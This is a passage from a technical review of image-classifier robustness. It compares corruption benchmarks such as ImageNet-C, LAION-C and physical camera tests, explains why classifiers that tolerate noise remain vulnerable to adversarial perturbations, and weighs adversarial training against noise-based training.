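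To keep the test fair, Hendrycks and colleagues removed every operation that overlapped with ImageNet-C, including contrast and brightness changes, and used no noise or blur. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) argued in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that this precaution is not enough. For example, averaging several copies of a picture, each shifted sideways by a different amount, produces an effect much like motion blur without any blur operation. In a small experiment on CIFAR-10, they trained networks on overlaid copies of images altered in various ways. Geometric alterations such as shifts greatly improved accuracy under motion blur, while colour changes did not help.

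They then devised a measure of similarity based on the average change in the values of a network's last hidden layer when images are altered. They sampled 100,000 augmentations from a training method and defined its distance from a corruption as the gap between the corruption's average change and that of the closest sample. Across 512 combinations of nine basic operations, a smaller distance generally went with a lower error. The rank correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, though it was poor for brightness.

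If similarity explains the gains, they should shrink on dissimilar corruptions. Mintun and colleagues created 30 new corruptions, kept the ten least like those in ImageNet-C, and adjusted the severities so that an ordinary network would do about equally well on both sets. The table gives average error rates for a ResNet-50. AutoAugment is a set of operations that a search program selected, and Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of the image.

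| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on the dissimilar list | Gain on ImageNet-C (points) | Gain on the dissimilar list (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |

AugMix and Patch Gaussian score equally well on ImageNet-C, but on the new list AugMix keeps about 60% of its gain and Patch Gaussian only an eighth. Five robust networks that did not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent decline, which supports the explanation. If two of the new list's ten corruptions are removed, the gains from AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian almost disappear, while AugMix still beats ordinary training by about three points. Augmentation can therefore still help, but a score on ImageNet-C alone overstates its general benefit, by an amount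 that depends on the method.

Mintun and colleagues liken a list of corruptions to a test set of only 15 examples, and recommend holding back a second, dissimilar list. Some recent work reports results on several lists. In *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested on ImageNet-C, the dissimilar list and a third set that accounts for scene depth. They found that a network's first layers are most stable under corruption early in training. Later in training, resetting those layers to their early state raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 43.1%, or to 46.5% with an improved training recipe.

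Other methods train directly on the test corruptions. *AR2* (Zhang, Wang and Zhao, 2025) repairs a separate copy of a network for each of the benchmark's 15 corruption types, using that type at severity 3. It reports an mCE of 30.4% on CIFAR-10-C, against 42.5% for AugMix. The comparison gives AR2 an advantage, because AugMix produces a single network that has not trained on any of the test corruptions. AR2 may suit a model owner who knows which corruption to expect, but its score is poor evidence of robustness to unexpected ones.

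RobustBench also ranks models on CIFAR-10-C. In an August 2025 copy of its undated page, two entries share first place with 92.78% corruption accuracy. One is an ensemble of networks with 95% of their weights removed, which has 96.56% clean accuracy. The other, NoisyMix, combines augmentation with added noise and has 96.73% clean accuracy. An ordinary network has 94.78% clean accuracy and 73.46% corruption accuracy. Corruption roughly doubles the ensemble's error rate but multiplies the ordinary network's by about five. The newest entries are from 2022. The leaders' corruption accuracy is within four points of their clean accuracy, so the test has little room left to separate good models.

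### LAION-C

ImageNet-C tests how a network handles unfamiliar corruptions only if the network did not see similar ones in training. That is a reasonable assumption for networks trained on ImageNet, whose photographs are fairly clean, but many newer networks are trained on LAION, a huge and largely unfiltered collection of web images. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found similar images, including noisy, blurred and heavily compressed ones. A high ImageNet-C score for a model trained on LAION may therefore reflect familiarity with the test corruptions rather than robustness to new ones.

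Li and colleagues designed six distortions that should be rare even on the web:

- Mosaic rebuilds the image from small tiles, each of which is another picture of a similar colour.
- Glitched displaces segments of the image, shifts the colour channels and adds horizontal lines.
- Vertical Lines redraws the image as bent vertical strokes in the original colours.
- Geometric Shapes covers it with overlapping squares, circles and stars.
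- Stickers pastes patches of other images over it.
- Luminance Checkerboard divides it into a grid and makes neighbouring cells much lighter or darker.

Each distortion has five intensities. At the highest intensity, either people or a standard vision model did no better than guessing. The test uses 16 broad classes, such as "dog" and "boat", with 273 photographs in each. It has about 131,000 distorted images in total.

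To check that these images are less familiar, Li and colleagues calculated the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far apart two collections of images are by comparing the average and spread of the values a network produces for each. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. There is no threshold at which images become unfamiliar, so the figures show only that LAION-C is less like the training data than ImageNet-C is. Li and colleagues also note that models score much lower on LAION-C, but this is weaker evidence because a test can be harder without being less familiar.

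The LAION-C paper evaluated 58 vision models, as well as the chatbots GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a smaller sample. Among nine models trained on LAION data, scores on LAION-C had a standard deviation of about 27 points, compared with about 10 on other tests of unfamiliar images. LAION-C can therefore distinguish between models that score similarly on other tests.

A distortion might also remove too much of an image for any model to classify it. Li and colleagues tested this by training one large model on 336,000 images with the same six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 24.6% to 67.4% on Stickers, from 51.2% to 93.6% on Vertical Lines and from 88.2% to 97.8% on Luminance Checkerboard, so most of the images still contained enough information. The experiment also shows how much exposure to a distortion can raise a score, which is the worry about ImageNet-C.

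For comparison, 19 students classified the images in a dark laboratory, completing 11,400 trials in total. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds, then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons, and good results earned a cash bonus. The best model scored far higher than the best person on Stickers, Geometric Shapes and Luminance Checkerboard. Their scores were close on the other three distortions, though people beat every model on the strongest version of Vertical Lines. A few years earlier, people had done much better than models on such tests.

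The comparison takes the best of 58 models and the best of 19 people separately for each condition, so it does not show that any one model beats people in every condition. The human scores are also imprecise, because each person gave an average of only 20 answers for each of the 30 combinations of distortion and intensity. Picking the highest of 19 such scores overstates human performance, so luck is unlikely to explain the models' large lead on three of the distortions.

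Models and people also tend to fail on different images. Li and colleagues measured this with error consistency, which is 1 if two observers make mistakes on exactly the same images and 0 if they agree no more often than chance. It ranged from 0 to 0.4 between people and models. The models probably use cues that people ignore, such as the background. People are therefore poor judges of which distorted photographs a model will get wrong, even if the model's average score is higher than any person's.

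### What a fixed list can represent

LAION-C's corruptions are unfamiliar because they are unrealistic. No working camera produces a mosaic of other pictures, so a LAION-C score is weak evidence of how a model will perform in fog. ImageNet-C's corruptions are closer to real conditions, and *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) tested how close. The study used models that label every pixel of a street scene as "road", "car" and so on, all trained on the same set of street photographs. It compared each model's performance on similar photographs with the 15 synthetic corruptions applied at severity 3 and on real photographs from the ACDC collection, taken at night or in fog, rain or snow.

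| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that the synthetic average is a reliable proxy for comparing models, which seems too generous. A correlation of 0.759 means that the synthetic score accounts for about 58% of the variation in the real one. That is useful for choosing models to test further, but a worse model could still rank first. The correlation also measures only relative performance, so a model could keep its rank and still lose far more accuracy in real weather than in the synthetic test. For a particular hazard, the matching corruption can be a poor guide, since synthetic frost tracks performance in real fog better than synthetic fog does. The brightness result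 is less surprising, because ImageNet-C's brightness corruption lightens images, while night darkens them.

ImageNet-C simulates fog by drawing a cloud over the picture without regard to distance, although real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues describe a newer dataset, ImageNet-3DCC, that corrects this by using the geometry of the scene. They also describe Continuously Changing Corruptions, which applies corruptions in pairs. ImageNet-C applies essentially one at a time, but a car's camera on a wet evening may produce noise, motion blur and compression in the same frame. The 15 corruption types in ImageNet-C form 105 pairs, and with five severities for each type, there are 2,625 pairwise combinations.

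Even for a single corruption, there is no agreed scale of severity. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) points out that image-quality datasets space severity levels by how different the pictures look to people, whereas corruption benchmarks increase a program's settings in fixed steps. "Severity 3" can therefore mean different things in different tests. A benchmark's list of corruptions can also omit a model's main weakness. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tested models that answer questions about pictures and found them highly sensitive to spatial changes and resampling, which covers resizing and similar operations. ImageNet-C contains little of this beyond pixelation and elastic stretching.

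Robustness can also be tested with a real camera. In *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) printed 1,000 pictures and photographed each one under six lighting conditions, with 27 manual camera settings and five automatic shots per lighting condition, for a total of 192,000 photographs. They used this dataset to test Lens, a method that tries several camera settings and keeps the photograph on which the classifier is most confident. The classifier was clearly more accurate with Lens than with the camera's automatic exposure. According to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), an earlier version of the dataset used pictures shown on a monitor, which gives off its own light, and only two lighting conditions.

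For *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks* (November 2026), Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues rephotographed 20 of the same pictures, varying only print size and camera zoom. The table gives accuracy averaged over 12 classifiers. Its last column shows what accuracy would have been if someone who knew the right answer had picked the best exposure for each picture and classifier.

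| Photographs | Automatic exposure | Lens | Best possible choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original benchmark | 28.43% | 49.03% | 74.58% |
| Small print, wide view | 53.89% | 52.33% | 79.17% |
| Small print, zoomed in | 60.94% | 59.50% | 81.33% |
| Large print, wide view | 86.31% | 85.08% | 94.67% |
| Large print, zoomed in | 87.61% | 87.00% | 95.75% |

Printing the pictures larger, with the same lighting and camera settings, raised accuracy under automatic exposure by about 32 points in the wide view. The advantage of Lens also disappeared in all four new sets, and on average it was absent in a small trial with real objects (scale models of a dog, a frog and two cars). Twenty pictures is a small sample, and the new photographs differ from the originals in camera, lighting and paper. It is therefore unclear from this study exactly why the original benchmark is so much harder, though its automatic-exposure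 shots look darker and blurrier.

Exposure clearly matters, since the best possible choice beats automatic exposure by at least eight points in every set. But the printer, the paper and the distance to the camera also affect a photograph of a print. To judge how a classifier will perform on a particular vehicle, a buyer would learn more from a modest number of labelled pictures taken by that vehicle's camera, in the weather it will meet, than from a one-point improvement in mCE.

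## Why a model can resist noise and still be easy to attack

Many classifiers that tolerate random noise in a photograph fail on an attacker's change, even though that change is often far smaller. Even a linear classifier, which only adds up weighted pixel values, can show how this happens.

### A linear classifier with 3,072 inputs

A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels and three colours, so it consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose a classifier multiplies each number xᵢ by a weight wᵢ of either +1 or −1 and adds up the results with a constant b:

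s(x) = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + b

The model answers "frog" if the score s is positive and "truck" if s is negative. Suppose a picture of a frog scores 200ε, where ε is the L-infinity budget.

The attacker lowers every value with a weight of +1 and raises every value with a weight of −1. Each change reduces the score, so using the full budget reduces it by 3,072ε. The score needs to fall by 200ε to reach zero, which takes 6.5% of the budget. If ε is 8/255, that is about half a brightness step per value. An attacker limited to whole steps can get the same effect by moving just over 1,600 of the 3,072 values by one step each.

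Now suppose that each value moves independently by a random amount between −ε and ε, with every amount equally likely. Each change has a variance of ε²/3. The variances of independent changes add, so the score has a variance of 3,072 × ε²/3 = 1,024ε² and a standard deviation of 32ε. The noise must lower the score by 200ε, or 6.25 standard deviations, to change the answer, and the probability of that is roughly 2 in 10 billion. Even if every value moved by the full ε, up or down at random, the answer would change only about once in 6,500 tries.

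The attacker's changes all push the score the same way, while random changes mostly cancel out. With n inputs, the attack moves the score by nε, while uniform noise changes it with a standard deviation of √(n/3) · ε. The attack therefore moves the score √(3n) times as far as typical noise does. This ratio is 3 for an image with three values, 96 for a CIFAR-10 image and 672 for a 224 by 224 colour image.

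### From an error rate in noise to the nearest error

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) used the same geometry in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* to predict how close the nearest error should be. They added Gaussian noise, which changes each pixel value by an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and measured distance with the L2 norm.

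Suppose that a classifier's decision boundary, where its answer changes, is flat and lies at distance d from a picture. Only movement straight towards the boundary matters, and the noise has a standard deviation of σ in that direction, as in every other. The error rate in noise is therefore μ = Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. Solving for d gives

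d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

If a classifier mislabels 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33 and the nearest error is at distance 0.23.

The formula does not contain the number of pixels, but the typical length of the noise, σ√n, grows with it. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so with σ = 0.1 the typical length is about 0.1 × 388 = 39. A classifier that is right on 99% of noisy copies at that distance still has an error about 170 times closer to the original. If the attacker can reach that error by spreading the change evenly over the picture, each value moves by only 0.0006, or about 0.15 of a brightness step. In a picture with only three values, the noise would have a typical length of 0.17, and the nearest error would be further away than most noisy copies.

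Even a large drop in the error rate under noise moves the nearest error only a little farther away. For a classifier with a flat boundary, reducing the error rate at σ = 0.1 from 1% to one in a million increases the distance to the nearest error only from 0.23 to 0.48. To withstand every change within an L2 budget of 0.5, which RobustBench uses for CIFAR-10, the classifier would need an error rate below about 3 in 10 million at the same noise level.

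### How well the formula holds

The calculation assumes that the boundary is flat, that the noise is Gaussian with the same strength in every pixel, and that the noise leaves the correct label unchanged. A neural network's boundary is not flat, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the σ at which the network mislabelled 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. The formula predicts that this error is 2.33σ from the image, and most of the measured distances were close to that. An adversarially trained network differed most from the prediction, and its errors were further away than expected. PGD can miss errors, so the true distances may be shorter than the measured ones.

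The formula is less reliable for a single picture. In one example, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda picture "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. The formula predicts a poodle error at distance 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. An attack that accepted any wrong label found an "indri" error at 0.024, about a tenth of the distance predicted for the poodle. Ford and colleagues also report one network that does not fit the pattern, an MNIST classifier for which adversarial training improved resistance to small attacks but not to noise. They attribute this to a decision boundary that is far from flat.

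A related theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, holds for a boundary of any shape. It concerns the distance to the nearest error from a noisy copy, rather than from the original picture. For any classifier with an error rate μ below one half, the median of this distance is at most −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ). A flat boundary reaches this limit, so a curved one cannot give a larger median distance at the same error rate. The five networks that Ford and colleagues tested were close to the limit. The theorem does not rule out the original picture being much further from an error than its noisy copies are, as with the MNIST network.

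The link also gives researchers a simple check on new defences. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken because the defences masked gradients, and found that none improved accuracy in noise. A large reported gain against attacks is therefore suspect if the defence brings no gain in noise, although the MNIST network would have failed this check even though its robustness to attacks had really improved.

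### Why blur and fog fall outside it

Gaussian noise is equally likely to move a picture in any direction, so a model's error rate under this noise is an average over all directions. That average is a very poor guide to the error rate in any one direction. Fog, for example, makes neighbouring pixels paler together, and blur changes each picture in one particular way that depends on its edges.

Two versions of the linear classifier can be equally robust to noise and attacks but respond differently to fog. Suppose the first has 1,536 weights of +1 and 1,536 of −1, and the second has 1,472 of +1 and 1,600 of −1. Both give the frog a score of 200ε, so they have the same error rate in noise and are equally easy to attack. If every pixel becomes brighter by 2ε, a crude stand-in for fog, the first classifier's score does not change. The second classifier's score falls by 2ε × 128 = 256ε, and its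 answer becomes "truck".

Even light compression can make noise violate the formula's assumptions. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on noisy pictures, and it labelled 57% of pictures correctly when a program added the most severe Gaussian noise directly. Its accuracy was 10% on ImageNet-C's published files, which contain the same kind of noise but are saved as JPEGs. People can hardly see the difference between the two versions.

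### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

The formula takes the error rate in noise as given, so it does not explain why training puts boundaries so close to ordinary photographs. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, make this objection and offer an explanation based on the data. They define a feature as any function g that turns a picture into a number, scaled to average zero. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

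average of y · g(x) > 0

and robustly useful if it remains so under attack:

average of [ min over δ of y · g(x + δ) ] > 0

A non-robust feature predicts the label on unmodified images but not on images an attacker has altered. For example, suppose that a feature g is 0.2 on every frog and −0.2 on every truck, and that an attacker can move it by 0.5 in either direction. If frogs are labelled 1 and trucks −1, the average of the label times g is 0.2 without an attack and −0.3 under the worst attack. Ordinary training uses any feature that lowers the loss, whether or not it is robust.

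To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues took each CIFAR-10 training picture, chose a new class at random and changed the picture slightly so that an ordinary network classified it as that class. They then relabelled the picture to match. A dog with an invisible change might now be labelled "cat", so almost the whole set looked mislabelled to a person. A new network trained on this set classified 63.3% of ordinary, correctly labelled test pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for training on the original data. The visible content of the training pictures did not predict their labels, so the network must have learned from the small changes, and what it learned also worked on unaltered photographs.

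In a harder version, all images from a given class received the same wrong label, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. Accuracy was still 43.7%. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both experiments in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and obtained accuracies of 62.0% and 33.4%.

Ilyas and colleagues also rebuilt the training pictures to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained network uses, then trained a new network on them in the ordinary way. The new network had 21.85% robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.5, compared with 0% after ordinary training on the original pictures and 70.90% after adversarial training. According to Crawford and colleagues, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) takes this shortfall to mean that robust features alone cannot make a network robust. They dispute this because they found that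 networks trained on the rebuilt pictures had learned non-robust features again, so the procedure had not removed them.

### Sensitivity to fine detail

Another explanation is the scale of the patterns a network uses. Any picture is a sum of waves of brightness. Low-frequency waves make up broad areas of light and dark, and high-frequency waves make up fine detail. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, trained networks on ImageNet pictures that kept only the finest detail. People could see almost nothing in these pictures, but the networks reached 50% accuracy.

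Adding one wave at a time to ordinary pictures, always with the same L2 norm, showed that ordinarily trained networks were highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Some waves raised the error rate on ImageNet above 90% while leaving the object recognizable. Noise spreads its strength over all frequencies, while a single wave concentrates it on one pattern to which the network may be sensitive.

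This account also suggests why noise and fog affect networks differently. Noise has much more of its strength in high frequencies than natural photographs do, whereas fog and low contrast mostly alter low frequencies. Training on noise or attacks makes networks rely less on fine detail, which improves their performance on noisy images but worsens it on foggy ones.

However, frequency alone does not explain robustness. Yin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency, but accuracy in the thickest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. How the frequency components line up to form a smooth haze evidently matters too.

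### Features that share dimensions

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) attributes the weakness to how a network stores information. Each layer represents a picture as a list of numbers. If the network needs to represent more features than the list has numbers, it must represent them as overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition. Changing one feature then affects the readings of others.

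Suppose a network stores three classes in two numbers, with class 1 along (1, 0), class 2 along (0, 1) and class 3 along (0.71, −0.71). Adding evidence for class 3 also raises the score of class 1 and lowers that of class 2. An attacker who wants the network to classify a class 1 picture as class 2 can therefore reduce the evidence for class 3, even though class 3 is neither the true answer nor the target. If class 3 lay along (0.71, 0.71) instead, this would not help, because both scores would fall equally.

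Stevinson and colleagues first used small artificial networks whose correct answer they could recalculate after every change. When a network had one dimension for each class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. With two dimensions, robust accuracy fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. The best attack they derived from the overlaps closely matched the attack PGD found, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.92, where 1 means the same direction.

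They then trained vision transformers, which process an image as a series of patches, on CIFAR-10. They inserted a layer of 10, 5, 3 or 2 dimensions just before the final classification step to give the ten classes progressively less room.

| Dimensions | Clean accuracy | CIFAR-10-C accuracy | Robust accuracy (L-infinity, 2/255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% |
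| 3 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% |
| 2 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% |

Narrowing the layer cut corruption accuracy by 27 points, while robust accuracy was low throughout. Stevinson and colleagues argue that if attacks succeeded only because a network had too little capacity, the two scores would fall together. This is weak evidence, because a robust accuracy of 13.8% has little room to fall. As a share of clean accuracy, corruption accuracy stays between 85% and 87% at every width, and robust accuracy rises slightly, from about 15% to 20%, even though the average overlap between class directions increased about fivefold. The table therefore does not show that more overlap in the last layer made these networks easier to attack.

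The evidence that overlap shapes the attacks is better. Stevinson and colleagues looked at classes that were neither the true answer nor the target, and compared each attack's effect on them with the effect expected from the overlaps. The correlation was 0.89 with two dimensions but only 0.16 with ten. The network with ten dimensions was about as easy to attack, so overlap in the last layer cannot be the main reason for its weakness, although overlap in earlier layers might contribute. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that interference is sufficient to create adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

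### Telling the explanations apart

These three accounts can all be partly true. For example, a predictive pattern may consist of fine detail, and a network may store it in a direction that overlaps with others. The accounts are also compatible with the distance formula, which predicts how close an error should be but not what the attacker exploits.

Testing an attack on retrained copies of a network helps show whether it exploits a pattern in the data. If it does, it should fool the copies too, because they will have learned the same pattern. Crawford and colleagues trained four copies from different random starting weights. They call attacks that barely affect the copies "adversarial bugs". Here, an attack counts as a bug if it moves the copies' average answer less than a tenth as far as a real change of class would. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, bugs made up 39.6% of successful attacks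 at an L-infinity budget of 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. The cut-off is arbitrary, but the trend suggests that patterns in the data explain most attacks at the usual budget of 8/255 and a smaller share at lower budgets.

Bugs also fail the relabelling test. When Crawford and colleagues built attacks designed not to transfer to the copies and trained a new network on the relabelled pictures, its accuracy was 11.3%, about the same as guessing. After a random combination of small rotations, crops, flips and colour changes, 86% of the attacked pictures went back to their original label, whereas 95% of ordinary PGD examples kept the wrong one. Bugs appear to occupy small, sharply curved regions, which a flat boundary describes poorly and random noise is especially unlikely to hit.

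Attacks should transfer between networks under either account, so transfer cannot show whether they use predictive patterns or interference. In Stevinson and colleagues' artificial networks, the share of attacks that transferred rose from 5% to 98% as the networks arranged their features more similarly. The relabelling test could distinguish the two accounts if researchers attacked a network with a very narrow layer and trained a much wider one on the relabelled pictures. The wider network should do well on ordinary photographs if the attacks used predictive patterns, but little better than guessing if they used only interference, because Stevinson and colleagues expect interference attacks to combine features in ways that natural pictures do not.

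The frequency account is easier to test, since a filter can remove the fine detail, or high frequencies, from an attack. The evidence shows that attackers can exploit fine detail, but that it does not explain attacks in general. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that attacks on CIFAR networks still do considerable damage after a filter removes either the high or the low frequencies, while attacks on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, depend mainly on low ones. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) also found large differences between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) reports that the frequencies a network is sensitive to also depend on its design and training.

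Explanations of attacks may not extend to weather and blur. In *Suppress and Diversify*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out that these corruptions alter the structure of the whole picture, and they define a robust feature as an internal value that changes little relative to the change in the picture. In a ResNet-18, such features became scarcer in deeper layers under both noise and fog. Keeping only the more stable half of the first layer's outputs led to a smaller loss of accuracy under corruption than keeping only the other half. Unlike the definition in Ilyas and colleagues, this one does not require a feature to predict the label, and it measures stability under a given corruption rather than under the worst small change. A feature can therefore be robust in fog even if an attacker can reverse it.

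## Whether protection against one kind of change carries over to the other

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation, so it would be more useful if it also protected against corruptions such as fog. Researchers disagree about whether it does. In *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019), Laugros, Caplier and Ospici concluded that the two kinds of robustness are independent. Ford and colleagues argued in the same year that attacks and noise expose the same weakness, so improving robustness to one should improve robustness to the other. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (2021), Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the link between the two depends on the size of the perturbations used in training.

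All three groups used networks that are small by today's standards and were trained only on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, so their numbers may not hold for large models trained on web images.

### Independent on average

Laugros and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks to sort ImageNet photographs into birds, dogs, insects, primates and fish. They scored each network by dividing its accuracy on altered pictures by its accuracy on unaltered ones, so a score of 1 means no loss of accuracy. The alterations included ten everyday changes, among them Gaussian noise, blur, lower contrast, shifts and rotations.

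A network trained on all ten everyday changes averaged 0.97 on them, compared with 0.85 for an ordinary network, but under a white-box PGD attack it scored 0.01 and the ordinary network scored 0.00. Another network, trained on PGD attacks, scored 0.42 under PGD but averaged 0.85 on the everyday changes, the same as the ordinary network.

The results behind that second average differ widely by corruption. PGD training raised the score for noise from 0.81 to 0.95 and for blur from 0.78 to 0.94, but lowered it for contrast from 0.87 to 0.75, for shifts from 0.89 to 0.81 and for brightness from 0.94 to 0.87. Calling this "independent" is misleading, because adversarial training had strong effects that happened to cancel out when averaged over this particular list.

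The gains and losses would not have cancelled out with a different list of corruptions. Laugros and colleagues included only one kind of noise and one kind of blur because they had found that a network that resists one kind of noise also resists the others, and likewise for blur. If the average counted noise three times and blur four times, as in ImageNet-C, the PGD-trained network would score about 0.88 and the ordinary one about 0.83, and adversarial training would seem to help.

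The result in the other direction is more reliable. Training on ten varied everyday changes gave almost no protection against white-box attacks, although training on nine of them helped slightly with the tenth.

### The size of the training budget

Ford and colleagues claim only that better adversarial robustness should improve "some types of corruption robustness". Their best evidence concerns Gaussian noise, where the error rate roughly predicts the distance to the nearest error. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training and training on noisy pictures both increased that distance and the amount of noise a network could tolerate, though adversarial training increased the distance more and noise training increased the tolerance more. On ImageNet they could test only noise training, because they knew of no public network that had robustly withstood attacks.

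Most other tests also used networks trained by someone else, at budgets chosen for resisting attacks. Kireev and colleagues instead trained a ResNet-18 at a range of budgets and tested each version on CIFAR-10-C. Corruption accuracy was 74.5% after ordinary training, 82.7% after adversarial training with an L-infinity budget of 1/255, and 73.8% at the usual 8/255. Accuracy also rose and then fell as they increased the L2 budget.

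| L2 budget in training | Corruption accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 74.6% |
| 0.01 | 78.2% |
| 0.05 | 81.9% |
| 0.1 | 83.4% |
| 0.2 | 82.9% |
| 0.5 | 79.4% |
| 1 | 73.7% |

Kireev and colleagues attribute the decline at larger budgets to lower accuracy on clean images. A network that misclassifies more clean images will tend to misclassify more corrupted ones too, and beyond a certain budget this outweighs the benefit of being less sensitive to small changes.

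The table can support all three positions, depending on which budgets are compared. Comparing 0 with 0.1 shows a gain of nine points, which suggests that the two kinds of robustness go together. Comparing 0 with 1 suggests that they are independent, and comparing 0.1 with 1 suggests that they conflict. Laugros and colleagues drew their attack sizes at random from a range equivalent to about 1/255 to 13/255, with an average near 7/255. At a budget of that size, the gain in the Kireev experiment has almost disappeared. The flat average that Laugros and colleagues found is therefore roughly consistent with the sweep, although the two experiments used different images and different lists of changes.

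The point at which the gain disappears also varies between networks. Ford and colleagues had found that a CIFAR-10 network trained at 8/255 did beat an ordinary one on CIFAR-10-C. Kireev and colleagues attributed the discrepancy to differences in architecture and training settings.

Picking the best of several budgets by test score can make a method look better than it is. To check for this, Kireev and colleagues chose the budgets again using the four extra corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich provide for tuning, and got the same budgets on CIFAR-10. A larger network gained about as much, improving from 75.6% to 84.8% when trained with L-infinity attacks.

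The nine-point gain on CIFAR-10 nearly disappeared on larger images, so it is not a safe assumption for photographs of ordinary size. On ImageNet-100, which has 100 of ImageNet's classes at 224 by 224 pixels, the best L-infinity budget raised corruption accuracy from 47.5% to 47.7%, and the best L2 budget raised it to 48.4%. A variant that perturbs the network's internal values as well as the pixels helped more when added to AugMix, raising accuracy from 59.3% to 61.1%.

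### Training on noise

Adding Gaussian noise to the training pictures takes less computation than attacking them, but the network can overfit to one noise level, which Kireev and colleagues call σ-overfitting. In a CIFAR-10 picture, noise with σ = 0.05 almost always has an L2 length close to 2.77. If a network trains only on such pictures, its examples therefore lie at about that distance from the originals, with none much closer. When Kireev and colleagues trained a network this way, its loss was lowest close to σ = 0.05 and higher for both weaker and stronger noise.

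Adversarial training avoids the problem because the attacker may use any change up to the budget, so the network has to do well on all of them. The protection even extends to much larger changes. The best L2 budget was 0.1, while most of the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C are at least ten times that length.

Noise training works better when half of the pictures in each batch are left clean. With the best noise level for each method, this raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 80.5% to 85.0%. On ImageNet-100-C, training on noisy pictures alone gave 46.7%, slightly worse than ordinary training, while the half-clean batches gave 55.2%. These scores somewhat overstate the benefit of noise training, since Gaussian noise is one of the test corruptions.

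Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, had already used the half-and-half recipe on the full ImageNet. They continued training a pretrained ResNet-50 with noise on half of the pictures and tried different values of σ. The best was about 0.5, which is very heavy noise. Accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 49.4%. Excluding the three noise corruptions, which gives a fairer measure of carry-over, it rose from 42.3% to 47.1%.

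Ford and colleagues trained an Inception network from scratch on noisy pictures, with a random σ of up to 0.4 for each picture, and raised its accuracy on ImageNet-C from 38.8% to 42.7%. Rusak and colleagues used the same architecture with their own recipe and got a much larger gain, from 41.6% to 50.2%. A weak result from noise training may therefore reflect the recipe more than a limit of noise training itself.

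Rusak and colleagues then replaced Gaussian noise with noise that a second network learns to produce:

1. The second network, the generator, turns Gaussian noise into a new kind of noise. It treats each pixel separately and never sees the picture.
2. A scaling step gives the noise a fixed L2 length, equivalent on average to Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5.
3. Training alternates between the two networks. The generator changes its noise to raise the classifier's loss, and the classifier adjusts to lower it.
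4. Half of each batch stays clean, 30% gets the latest noise and 20% gets noise from earlier versions of the generator, so that the classifier does not forget them. From time to time a new generator starts from scratch.

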